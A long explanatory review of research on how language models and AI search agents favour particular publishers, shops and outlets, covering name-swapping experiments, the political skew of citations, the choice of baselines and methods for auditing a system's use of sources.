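For example, if a site has a strength of 4 and *ν* is 2.5, the relative probabilities against an average site are 4, 1 and 5, so the agent selects only the stronger site's item 40% of the time and only the other item 10% of the time. The site's preference score is the difference, +30 percentage points. The researchers classed a site as preferred or dispreferred if its rating differed significantly from the average, and as neutral otherwise.

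Every agent preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. For the four most frequent sites in each domain, 110 of the 144 agent-site combinations had significant scores, with medians of +15 for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. Preferences were largely similar across agents. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

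Song and colleagues next compared items that differed by one requirement, counting only the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. The agents selected the less suitable item 68% of the time (the median across agents and domains) when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from an avoided one. They selected it 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral. Avoided sites generally affected the choice more than preferred ones did.

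These figures don't isolate the effect of a site's name. Song and colleagues used the same searches to classify the sites and calculate the 68%, so clearer descriptions, or items that were better in ways the user hadn't mentioned, could have made a site count as preferred and also raised the 68%. They therefore hid the names and addresses in the same lists of results, then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of dispreferred sites by 5.9. In nine of eleven agents, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the total change.

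They also swapped the sources within matched pairs. Every agent in every domain was more likely to select an item when it appeared under a preferred site's name, although a few of the differences for accommodation were small. The increase ranged from 19 to 65 points for products, 3 to 24 for accommodation and 9 to 21 for scholarly papers. Selecting papers is the closest of the three tasks to a research agent's work, but it is still simpler than deciding how much weight to give one paper's findings against another's.

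### Why asking a model whom it trusts is not enough

Models' stated preferences between sources don't always match their choices, so asking a model which publishers it trusts is much easier than testing it but less reliable. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models questions such as which of two sources is more credible, and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. They made 195 comparisons, covering 15 contrasts between sources for each model. In 139, the stated preference had the same direction as the observed one but was stronger. In 38, about one in five, the model significantly preferred one kind of source when asked and the opposite kind when choosing between facts.

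The models also agreed with one another more in their stated preferences than in their actual choices. For instance, only Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people over older ones when choosing between facts, but both favoured older people when asked directly. An auditor who relied on the stated answers would have missed how these two models differed from the others.

Khan and colleagues found a similar gap. In their direct test, a model ranked two publishers by name. In their indirect test, it chose between two equivalent articles, papers or products labeled with the publishers' names. For each test, they measured how much success rates varied between publishers. When Ministral-8B ranked shopping sites directly, the standard deviation of their success rates was 28.8 points, about what a perfectly consistent ranking would produce. When it chose between products, the standard deviation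 was 0.4 points, so the site names had almost no effect on its choices.

The two kinds of test differ in ways that would explain this. A direct question gives the model only the publishers' names, and having to pick one turns even a slight preference into a clear ranking. The question may also prompt the model to repeat what people commonly write about publishers' reputations. When the model has a task and text to judge, the name is only one of several influences. GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing articles.

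A model's stated preferences can still help an auditor decide which publishers to test. But a developer's assurance that its model ranks sources sensibly is weak evidence if it is based on those preferences.

### Where the preferences come from

Song and colleagues found that sites whose items met users' requirements well tended to have higher preference scores. They suspected that models learn this connection in training and then use the site as a shortcut, without judging each item properly. To test this, they trained three small models by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to give the better one. The better response always chose the product that met more of the user's requirements. They varied only how often that product came from a particular site.

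After 5,000 training pairs, the models chose between products that met the requirements equally well. The table shows how often they selected the site in question, first for invented sites and then for Amazon against three rivals:

| Training pairs in which the site had the better product | Invented site selected | Amazon selected |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | 49–51% | 49.7–51.9% |
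| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The training never rewarded choosing a site for its name. A developer who rewards only good choices could therefore still create a source preference by accident, if those choices come more often from certain publishers. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that commercial models acquired their preferences this way.

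Other findings suggest that later training matters too. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models built on the same version of Llama but trained differently afterwards. Park and Kim found that outlets' names had more effect on models trained to follow instructions than on the versions trained only to predict text.

A simpler explanation would be that models favour outlets whose names often appear near words of praise in their training text. Khan and colleagues counted the documents in ten large collections of training text that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. The developers' training data is private, and a single phrase is a crude measure of reputation, so this result rules out only the simplest version of the explanation.

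The preference may also depend on what a page leaves out. When a user set a price limit and the search results gave no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop on the ground that it usually had low prices. Song and colleagues tested this by adding the same suitable price to both products in matched pairs. They also tried two instructions. One stated that the shop had no relation to the price, and the other that the dispreferred shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the product from the preferred shop:

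| Model | No change | Same price added | Told the shop is unrelated to price | Told the other shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price reduced the preference in every model, but only Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B showed a large reduction. Missing prices explain little of the preference in the other three. The models may have inferred other missing facts, such as delivery times, from the shop, or the products may have differed in ways that the matching did not control for.

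The two explanations are compatible. A model could learn in training that a publisher's items are usually good, and that knowledge would be most useful when an item's description is incomplete.

### What reduces source preference

Balanced training does the most to remove the shortcut, bringing the preference for Amazon close to zero. But a developer has to know which publishers to balance, and there are far more news outlets and journals than shops in this experiment. Perfect balance would also teach a model to ignore real differences in quality. That may be harmless when a product's description contains everything the user needs, but it is riskier when the model can't check a factual claim.

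Supplying missing information doesn't have this drawback. A research agent could open the full paper and look for its sample size and methods instead of relying on the journal's name. But the agent can find only what the pages contain, and in Song and colleagues' test, all five models still chose the preferred shop more than half the time after the missing information was supplied.

Instructions have had mixed success in reducing source bias. Asking models in general terms to be unbiased failed in both studies of political news, and telling shopping agents that the shop did not affect the price changed their choices by at most 1.3 points. Telling them that the shop they disfavored was cheap worked better, but this only counters one assumption with another that may be false.

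Park and Kim had more success with a long prompt that GPT-4.1 revised repeatedly, using bias measurements as feedback. The prompt grew from 550 to 2,969 characters and led the model through an article's evidence before it judged the article's politics. Outlets' names then rarely shifted Qwen-2.5-72B's judgements in the expected political direction. Agreement with that direction fell from 0.61 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average size of the shifts fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, so the names still changed the answers, but less predictably. With the same prompt, Gemma-2-27B's shifts became much smaller but still mostly followed the outlets' politics.

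Repetition needs a different remedy, because it makes models stop favouring the official source. Telling models that repetition shouldn't influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models they had tested. They trained a copy to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when the table appeared once. They also penalised the copy for departing from the original's answers when nothing was repeated.

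This method, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79% when a claim from a government source conflicted with an unsourced claim, and kept 73% of the original preference for the government source. It also worked for government and social media sources even though the training had included only newspapers and private individuals. The method preserves the model's original preferences, including any unjustified ones.

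The most direct remedy is to hide publishers' names from the model. Dai and colleagues advise against this because the names help distinguish reputable journalism from unverified pages, and without them a system would be more vulnerable to planted misinformation.

### When a publisher's name is good evidence

Dai and colleagues' objection to hiding names is also the best defence of source preference. A model can rarely check a factual claim itself, and the publisher's record is often the best available guide to whether the claim is true. Suppose one outlet is right about health 90% of the time and another 80%, and their errors are independent. If they disagree on a health question and exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the first outlet are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.8 × 0.1, or 2.25 to 1, so it has a 69% chance of being right.

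If the model must choose and has no other information, it should choose the first outlet every time. A selection rate of 100% is therefore compatible with a modest and well-founded difference in trust. This affects how to interpret all four label experiments, because a model that breaks ties by publisher can have a very strong measured preference and do little harm. The model would be wrong to report the first outlet's claim as settled, or to stick with that outlet when the second had clearly better evidence.

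A better test is to measure how much evidence it takes to outweigh the source's name. In this example, evidence in the articles that favoured the second outlet by more than 2.25 to 1 should reverse the choice. Song and colleagues' comparison of unequal items comes closest to such a test. An agent has probably given the booking site too much weight if the site's name leads it to select a hotel without the parking the user asked for. But the agent may also have had reasons that the list of requirements didn't capture.

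Justified trust should also depend on the subject. Khan and colleagues found that models recommending papers for a seminar chose those labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health but only 19% when they were about computer vision, as one would expect of a sensible reader. There were exceptions, such as the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* ranking above a specialist workshop on machine translation for papers in computational linguistics.

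GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its handle on the social network X, although the publisher was the same. Models also responded differently depending on whether a source's age was given in years or as the equivalent founding date. Both results suggest that the models respond partly to the wording itself rather than to what it reveals about the source, which an impostor with a similar name could exploit.

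Invented sources are a harder case because they have no record of accuracy to justify trust. Trusting an invented civil registry's date of birth is still easier to defend than trusting an invented newspaper's, because real registries usually have the original documents. But the type of source is only a rough guide. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although newspapers generally rank above individuals. They also point out that outside interests can capture official institutions, and that marginalised people may sometimes know better than the institutions that speak about them.

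For political news, a decisive test would compare outlets with equal records of accuracy but different leanings. If models still favoured the left-leaning names after the names were swapped, accuracy could not explain the preference. If the preference disappeared, the earlier results would look more like trust in accurate outlets that happen to lean left. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues matched outlets this way.

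## Which outlets are cited on political questions, and what counts as a skew

Experiments that swap publishers' names show that a name can change a model's choice. Finding out which outlets people see when they use an AI search engine requires a separate method, in which researchers collect citations from working systems and classify the outlets. Most of these audits report a political lean, but they disagree about its direction, largely because they compare the citations with different baselines.

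### News citations in everyday use

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined citations from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search models and choose the better answer. Between March and May 2025, visitors held about 24,000 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news sites.

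A few outlets received a large share of the news citations. OpenAI's models gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press, and their 20 most cited outlets received 67.3%. The top 20 received 31.9% of Google's news citations and 28.5% of Perplexity's.

Yang scored each outlet's political leaning using DomainDemo, a dataset based on more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts were matched to US voter registration records. An outlet scores close to −1 if mostly Democrats share it and close to +1 if mostly Republicans do. Yang classed scores below −0.33 as left-leaning and scores above 0.33 as right-leaning. For quality, Yang used a scale from 0 to 1 that other researchers had built by combining several existing ratings, and treated scores above 0.5 as high quality.

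| Provider | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

The paper's text gives the centre shares of Google and Perplexity the other way round, but the rows add up to 100% only as shown here.

Left-leaning outlets received at least about 20 times as many citations as right-leaning ones from every provider, a result Yang calls a pronounced liberal bias. But most citations went to centrist outlets, and the size of the lean depends on which outlets count as centrist. Yang's scores place *The Guardian*, CNN and *The New York Times* in the centre, and a rater who placed them on the left would report a much larger lean.

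The scores also work badly for foreign outlets because they reflect which Americans share a site. *El País*, *Le Monde* and the Russian business site RBC all count as left-leaning, whatever their political position at home. Together, these three accounted for 3.9 percentage points of OpenAI's 14.5% left-leaning share.

Most of the questions were not about politics. Yang found little connection between a question's topic and the share of left-leaning citations, and concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the systems rather than from what people ask. The data don't show which part of the system is responsible, because they include the citations but not the pages each search returned. The models may simply have passed on the search engine's mix of outlets. In 1,534 comparisons between answers that both cited news, users' preferences were not related to the political leaning or quality of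 the outlets.

### Left of centre, right of Google News

*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) compares the news outlets listed by three models with those shown on Google News. During one week in May 2025, Minici, Consonni and colleagues asked each model for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs. On average, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed outlets further to the right than those on Google News, while Gemini 2.0 Flash listed outlets slightly further to the left. The models also drew on fewer outlets, between 11 and 15 per topic compared with about 20 on Google News.

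OpenAI's models therefore look left-leaning in Yang's audit and right-leaning in this one, although the data come from the same few months. Both results can be true. A list made up mostly of news agencies, with some left-leaning papers and almost no right-leaning ones, is to the left of an even split but to the right of a Google News page with more left-leaning papers. All three models gave *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* less prominence than Google News did. Google News is also a questionable neutral baseline, since Yang cites earlier audits that found a left lean in Google's results.

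Some differences between systems have little to do with political leaning. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships. GPT-4o-mini ranked these outlets higher, and gave them a larger share of its results, than the other systems did. Commercial ties may have influenced the ranking, or OpenAI's search may just reach partners' articles more easily.

Citations can also skew by country and language. Researchers at Karlstad University asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in English, German, Swedish, and Traditional and Simplified Chinese. According to the university's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025), Copilot relied heavily on British and American media, such as *The Economist* and the BBC, in all five languages. When asked in Swedish, it cited none of Sweden's major commercial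 news outlets, although they had covered the election. A left–right score would miss this skew. Almost 40% of the citations to professional news media were also misattributed, factually wrong or both, so a count of outlets includes articles that Copilot misreported.

Readers may not notice every outlet that appears in the citation data. A study of more than 17,000 Google results in Australia, collected between April and June 2025, found that nearly half of the political and news searches produced an AI Overview. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports that searches about political issues produced the longest explanations, often without prominent source links in the text. On those searches, the mix of outlets may influence readers mainly by shaping what the summary says.

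### Election audits in 2026

Models cite different sources on questions about how to vote. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 on election questions from ten US states. For questions about voting procedures, 60% of citations went to government sites and 25% to civic nonprofits. For questions containing a false or misleading claim, such as widespread voting by noncitizens, 40% of citations went to news media. The researchers saw no tendency among the models to cite partisan sources.

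This is reassuring for voting procedures, which usually have an official answer. It is weaker evidence about contested policy questions, which no government site can settle. The source mix was also a poor guide to accuracy. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on procedures and 38% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, yet these were the two most accurate models.

De la Fuente and colleagues found signs that models favour their developers' own platforms. On the misleading questions, Meta's model, Muse Spark, gave 20% of its citations to social media, and 99% of those went to Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. YouTube, which Google owns, received 77% of Gemini's social media citations.

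States United's *AI and Elections* found that Wikipedia supplied 12.3% of the 3,481 links cited in AI answers about elections, which is a problem for facts that change quickly, such as who is running. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which four chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers on foreign policy. That share doesn't show whether the chatbots presented those outlets as neutral reporters or quoted them for their governments' positions.

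*VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) found that during Japan's 2026 election, the press supplied 46.4% to 60.9% of the citations from four AI search engines, while independent institutions supplied only 1.4% to 3.0%. The main concern it raises is how much of the rest came from pages that parties and candidates can easily write or change.

The most informative recent test is an experiment and not a field audit. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six current models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each question came with ten fixed search results in random order. By the ratings of AllSides, three were from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones. The tenth made a false or conspiratorial claim. Hagar scored the first three articles that each answer cited:

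Balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ (articles counted, up to three)

All six models leaned left, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol's score amounts to about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article in every three. Hagar controlled both the search engine and the order of the results, so neither can explain the lean.

Hagar then added one sentence about the user, like the "memory" that commercial chatbots can store. A note that the user was a Republican moved the balance 0.125 to the right, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity had a similar effect on the balance. It also raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited the false or conspiratorial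 article from 24% to 54%. OpenAI's three models never cited those articles.

Minici and colleagues found no significant change when they described the user's politics, age, sex or wealth to older models, so this sensitivity may be new or may depend on the task. Most field audits use accounts with no history, so their figures may not describe what a long-standing user sees.

### Slanted sources and slanted answers

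An answer can lean a different way from its sources, so measuring its slant requires reading its arguments. Schaul (2026) did this for *The Washington Post* in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Schaul gave AI models political questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and told the models to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

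The results for four of the models, as Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives them, were:

| Developer | Only left-leaning arguments | Both | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Schaul asked every question five times and had another model classify the repeats. Its classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the balance of arguments stayed fairly stable. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that people don't normally use its products this way and that Claude usually has more room for context. The word limit probably encouraged one-sided answers, but Google's model covered both sides within the same limit.

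In the earlier study that supplied the test's questions, more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers from 24 models, so the test doesn't depend entirely on one reporter's judgement of what counts as left-leaning. Stanford GSB reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

In Yang's figures, OpenAI's models cited the smallest share of left-leaning outlets of the three providers and Google's the largest, but in Schaul's test OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided arguments and Google's the most balanced. The comparison is loose, because the tests used different questions and took place a year apart, and Schaul's method does not mention web search. GPT-5.5 allows a closer comparison. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* names it as the OpenAI model in Schaul's test, and it is also the model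 that gave 95% of its citations on voting procedures to government sites. Those citations alone would have given an auditor no reason to expect its answers on policy to lean so heavily to one side.

A third kind of measurement is to count which parties an answer mentions. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) put neutral questions to four search engines, ChatGPT and Copilot in the week before each of two 2024 elections, for the European Parliament and the US presidency. In the European election, the search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right far more than any other political family. In the US election, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, and the share was 62% when the economy was excluded.

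These findings seem to contradict the reports of a left lean, but Damião and colleagues did not measure the tone of the mentions. Many may have come from articles in left-leaning newspapers criticising the radical right. The same results page could then count as left-leaning if judged by its outlets and right-leaning if judged by the parties it mentions.

A report that an AI system "leans left" should specify whether this refers to the outlets it cites, its arguments or the parties it mentions, because none of these measurements can replace the others. Google's model gave both sides on whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and some readers will regard that balance as a fault.

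### Four baselines for the same citations

Suppose an auditor finds that 60% of an AI search engine's citations on political questions go to left-leaning outlets, 25% to centrist outlets and 15% to right-leaning ones. The searches had returned 120 pages, of which 60 were left-leaning, 30 centrist and 30 right-leaning. A rating organisation considers 100 of these pages reliable, of which 58 are left-leaning, 26 centrist and 16 right-leaning. In a national survey, left-leaning outlets have 40% of the news audience, centrist outlets 35% and right-leaning outlets 25%.

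| Baseline | Left / centre / right | Left's excess | Right's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 26.7 points | 18.3 points |
| News audience | 40 / 35 / 25 | 20 points | 10 points |
| Pages the search returned | 50 / 25 / 25 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Reliable pages the search returned | 58 / 26 / 16 | 2 points | 1 point |

The auditor could honestly report a large skew or almost none. Expressed as selection ratios, the left's share ranges from 1.8 down to 1.03.

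Equal shares are easy to calculate and don't require a judgement about quality, but they depend on how many categories the auditor uses. AllSides has five, with two on each side of the centre. Giving each an equal share would set the baseline for the two left-leaning categories at 40%, and the excess would fall from 26.7 points to 20 for the same citations. An equal split also assumes that each group has published an equal amount of useful material on every question.

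The pages the search returned are a better baseline for judging the model itself, because leaving out a page it never received is hardly evidence that the model is biased. This baseline is too lenient for judging the whole system, because it includes any skew in the search. Hagar avoided the problem by making the returned set even, so the two baselines nearly matched.

Limiting the baseline to reliable pages makes most sense if better sources deserve more weight. In this example, it removes nearly all of the skew because the rating organisation rejected 14 of the 30 right-leaning pages and only 2 of the 60 left-leaning ones. That result depends on whether the rejections were fair. If seven of the 14 right-leaning pages were in fact reliable, the left's share of the reliable set would be 58 out of 107, or 54%, and its excess would rise from 2 points to about 6.

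Audience shares can serve as a baseline for comparing a system's citations with what people already read. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* used this baseline for 287 answers about Iceland's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union, with a national survey showing the political views of each outlet's readers. The system cited outlets whose audiences were further right than the population, by 0.17 on a scale where 0 is the national balance. Unlike a search for untrustworthy citations, the comparison also revealed that the system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source.

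But popularity is weak evidence of accuracy. A system that cited outlets in proportion to their readership would often cite popular but careless ones, and it would have no reason to prefer a specialist publication that few people read.

The Icelandic study also shows how unstable a measured skew can be. The researchers ran the same questions through the same model a few days apart from the main collection, with a nearly identical prompt, but collected the citations in a structured format. The rightward lean disappeared (−0.01), and RÚV, the public broadcaster, received 50 citations. An auditor who had made only one of these runs would have reported either a right-leaning system that ignored RÚV or a neutral one that used it.

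Sample size also limits which differences can be detected. With 100 citations, a measured share of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The excess over equal shares would be clear, the 10-point excess over the returned pages would be borderline, and the 2-point excess over the reliable pages would be indistinguishable from chance. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,300 independent citations, and more in practice, since citations within one answer tend to be similar.

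A finding of skew is stronger if it holds against several baselines. Damião and colleagues found that Google mentioned the radical right in Europe more than all three of their baselines would justify, by 30 points compared with opinion polls, 32 compared with the previous election and 17 compared with news coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would justify, but not more than the news media did. Whether ChatGPT was skewed therefore depends on whether an answer should reflect voters or the news.

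### Who rates the outlets

Every baseline except a simple list of outlets requires somebody to decide which way each outlet leans, and the reliability baseline also requires deciding which ones to trust. Organisations such as AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check publish their own judgements. Wikipedia's editors grade frequently discussed sources from "generally reliable" to "deprecated" after public debate. DomainDemo and the Icelandic survey instead use data on who reads or shares an outlet. This avoids having anyone judge the articles, but it is only indirect evidence of what the outlet publishes.

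Ratings of outlets' political leaning seem to agree fairly well. Yang reports that DomainDemo's creators found that its ratings agreed closely with those from AllSides, Media Bias/Fact Check and several academic datasets. But raters can agree on the order of outlets from left to right and still disagree about where to divide them into groups, and each group's share of citations in an audit depends on where those divisions are.

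The choice of reliability ratings can change a result more directly. Using Media Bias/Fact Check, Minici and colleagues found that the outlets Claude cited were slightly less factual than those on Google News, and that Gemini's were about the same. Using Wikipedia's list, they found that all three models cited more reliable outlets than Google News did. The two raters may disagree, but the difference could also come from how many of the results each one covers. Judging by the paper's statistics, Media Bias/Fact Check rated about 4,700 of the 5,446 results and Wikipedia only about 3,050, so the second comparison leaves out many lesser-known outlets.

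One outlet's rating can also greatly change the share of citations counted as low quality. In Yang's data, indiatimes.com, the domain of *The Times of India*, is rated low quality and received 4.3% of the news citations from Google's models, more than half of their low-quality news citations. If the raters had placed it above the threshold, Google's record would have looked about as good as OpenAI's.

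It is harder to tell whether the raters are biased. If they score right-leaning outlets lower on average, it may be because those outlets publish more errors, or because the raters look harder for errors in outlets they dislike. Agreement between raters doesn't rule out bias, because people with similar backgrounds can share a prejudice. Combining their ratings into one scale, as in Yang's quality scores, would preserve any shared prejudice and make the ratings look more objective.

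The Icelandic study offers limited evidence. Five experts reviewed the system's answers and flagged at least one source in 35% of the web-search answers they read, usually as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The outlets they flagged most were also the ones the public rated least politically independent in a separate survey, so the flags don't seem to reflect the experts' quirks. But these outlets' audiences were also right-leaning and nationalist, so either real unreliability or political prejudice could explain the flags.

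Every page on Vísir, a mainstream news site, that an expert called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public. The experts were evidently judging individual articles and not just the outlet, and a single score for Vísir would be wrong for many of its pages. But two experts independently flagged a source in only six answers, so nobody knows how consistent these judgements are.

### Reliability, prejudice or access

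People who attribute the lean to reliability point out that AI search engines rarely cite poor sources. By Yang's measure, about 90% or more of each provider's news citations went to high-quality outlets. Damião and colleagues note that many of the most widely trusted US outlets are classed as left-leaning, so a system that preferred trusted outlets would often cite left-leaning ones even if it had no information about their politics. Similarly, the 27-point excess in the invented example almost disappears when the baseline contains only reliable pages.

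This argument explains the scarcity of right-leaning outlets better than the number of left-leaning ones. Reuters and the Associated Press count as both high-quality and centrist, so a system could choose reliable sources without leaning left. In the comparison with Google News, GPT-4o-mini's outlets were more factual and also further to the right, so preferring reliable sources doesn't always move a list to the left.

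The main evidence for prejudice comes from experiments in which swapping publishers' names moves models' choices towards left-leaning outlets, even though the text stays the same. Hagar also found that current models lean left even when the available sources are balanced. But Hagar balanced the sources by political leaning, not by accuracy, and the right-leaning articles may also have been less suitable. Most of the articles came from real chatbots' citations, but these included too few right-leaning ones for three of the five questions, so Hagar found five of the 15 right-leaning articles through a separate search. If those five fitted the questions less well, a model with no political preference could have passed over them.

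A system may also cite whatever sources it can access. The Karlstad researchers attribute the absence of major Swedish outlets to publishers blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, describe a similar problem in Japan. Before the 2026 election, they asked five models for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters. When the voter held left-leaning positions, all five tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held the same positions. When given no positions, the models showed no uniform left-wing bias.

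Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to access, since the Communist Party's website and newspaper are fully open while major Japanese news outlets block AI crawlers. The models also often mistook the party's newspaper for independent journalism. For GPT-5 Mini, party websites were the largest group of sources in 42.2% of responses. Access is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't fully fit the citations. The version of Grok that also searched X relied most often on national newspapers, yet stating a left-leaning position raised its rate of recommending the Communist Party more than any other model's.

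If access is the cause, the lean may have nothing to do with how the model weighs sources, and training it to be fairer would not give it access to newspapers it cannot open. But the lean affects readers the same way in either case.

The three explanations lead to different predictions. As in the name-swapping experiments, a lean that persisted among equally accurate and relevant articles would be evidence against reliability as the cause. Comparing countries would also help, because a preference for reliable sources should lean right in countries where the most accurate outlets do, while a political prejudice should favour the same side everywhere. If access is the cause, an outlet's citations should rise soon after it lifts its block or signs an agreement with the developer, even if its articles stay the same.

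Finding equally accurate articles requires a measure of accuracy that doesn't come from the disputed ratings. Fact-checkers could judge individual articles with the publishers' names removed, including articles that the system received but didn't cite. Using fact-checkers from across the political spectrum would show whether they find the same errors. None of these audits had such a measure, so their evidence about which outlets the systems cited is stronger than their evidence about why.

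The Icelandic case shows that the direction of a lean is not enough to identify its cause. In the main run, the system's citations leaned right, included outlets that experts distrusted and left out the broadcaster that the public considered most independent. Neither a preference for reliable sources nor a left-wing bias would produce that list. A nearly identical run produced a neutral list, so the cause may have been a detail of how the researchers called the model.

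## How to audit a model's use of sources

A skewed source list can have several causes, and an auditor can separate them only by planning the comparisons before collecting answers. Researchers have mostly used the necessary methods one or two at a time. A full audit would combine them in a fixed order, starting by defining what counts as neutral.

### Fixing the standard first

The auditor should first write down what a neutral system would do, including any extra weight it would give better sources. The choice of this baseline can determine whether the same citations show a large skew or almost none, so the auditor should publish the baseline, the main measurement and the smallest difference that would matter before seeing any results.

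Some definitions of neutrality would let a slanted selection of sources pass. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI*, a researcher's blog post, rejects the ideal of "some true neutral center" and defines neutrality as transparency about sources plus accurate information. This definition avoids arguments about where the centre lies, but an answer that accurately reported and linked to three studies while omitting seven with contrary findings would arguably meet it. An audit of selection therefore needs a standard that also covers omitted evidence.

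### Wording each question from both sides

Auditors can avoid choosing topics that suit them by taking the list from an outside source. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) drew most of its 100 topics from US party platforms and prominent cultural issues. OpenAI wrote five questions on each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. Anthropic uses pairs of requests, and eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives as an example asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens healthcare.

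Paired requests of this kind test whether a model helps both sides equally well. They are less suitable for auditing sources, because a user who asks for one side's arguments should get that side's sources. A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the answer that the question implies, as in "Has the congestion charge made the city's air cleaner?" and "Has the congestion charge failed to make the city's air cleaner?"

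Suppose that half the studies in the evidence pool found cleaner air, and that those studies receive 70% of the citations when the question implies success and 40% when it implies failure. The average is 55%, so the system leans 5 points towards success regardless of wording. The wording shifts the share by 15 points in either direction, which is half the difference between the two results. An auditor who asked only the question implying success would report a lean of 20 points.

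A few settled questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, make a useful control. If the scoring method penalises a system for its one-sided answer to that question, it rewards false balance.

### Building the evidence pool

The auditor has to assemble the pool of sources without using the system being audited. A recent systematic review can supply the studies for many medical questions. For other subjects, two people can search separately, using different databases and search engines, and a specialist can add what they missed.

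The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how complete the pool is. Suppose Ana finds 60 relevant documents, Ben finds 50, and 30 appear in both sets. Ben found half of Ana's documents, so if the searches were independent, he probably found about half of all the relevant documents, which would make the total about 100. Together they have 80, so about 20 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both people will tend to find the same prominent documents.

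Coders then read each document with the publisher's name removed and record which side it supports and how good its evidence is. They also group copies of the same report, so that a press release reprinted twenty times counts as one piece of evidence.

### Recording each search

For every run, the auditor logs the queries, the returned pages and their order, the pages the agent opened, the citations and the final answer. The auditor also saves a copy of each page, since pages change. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* used a search tool that always ranked documents the same way, so that every trial could be replayed. It also gave each agent a fixed number of actions, so that no condition allowed more searching than the one it was compared with.

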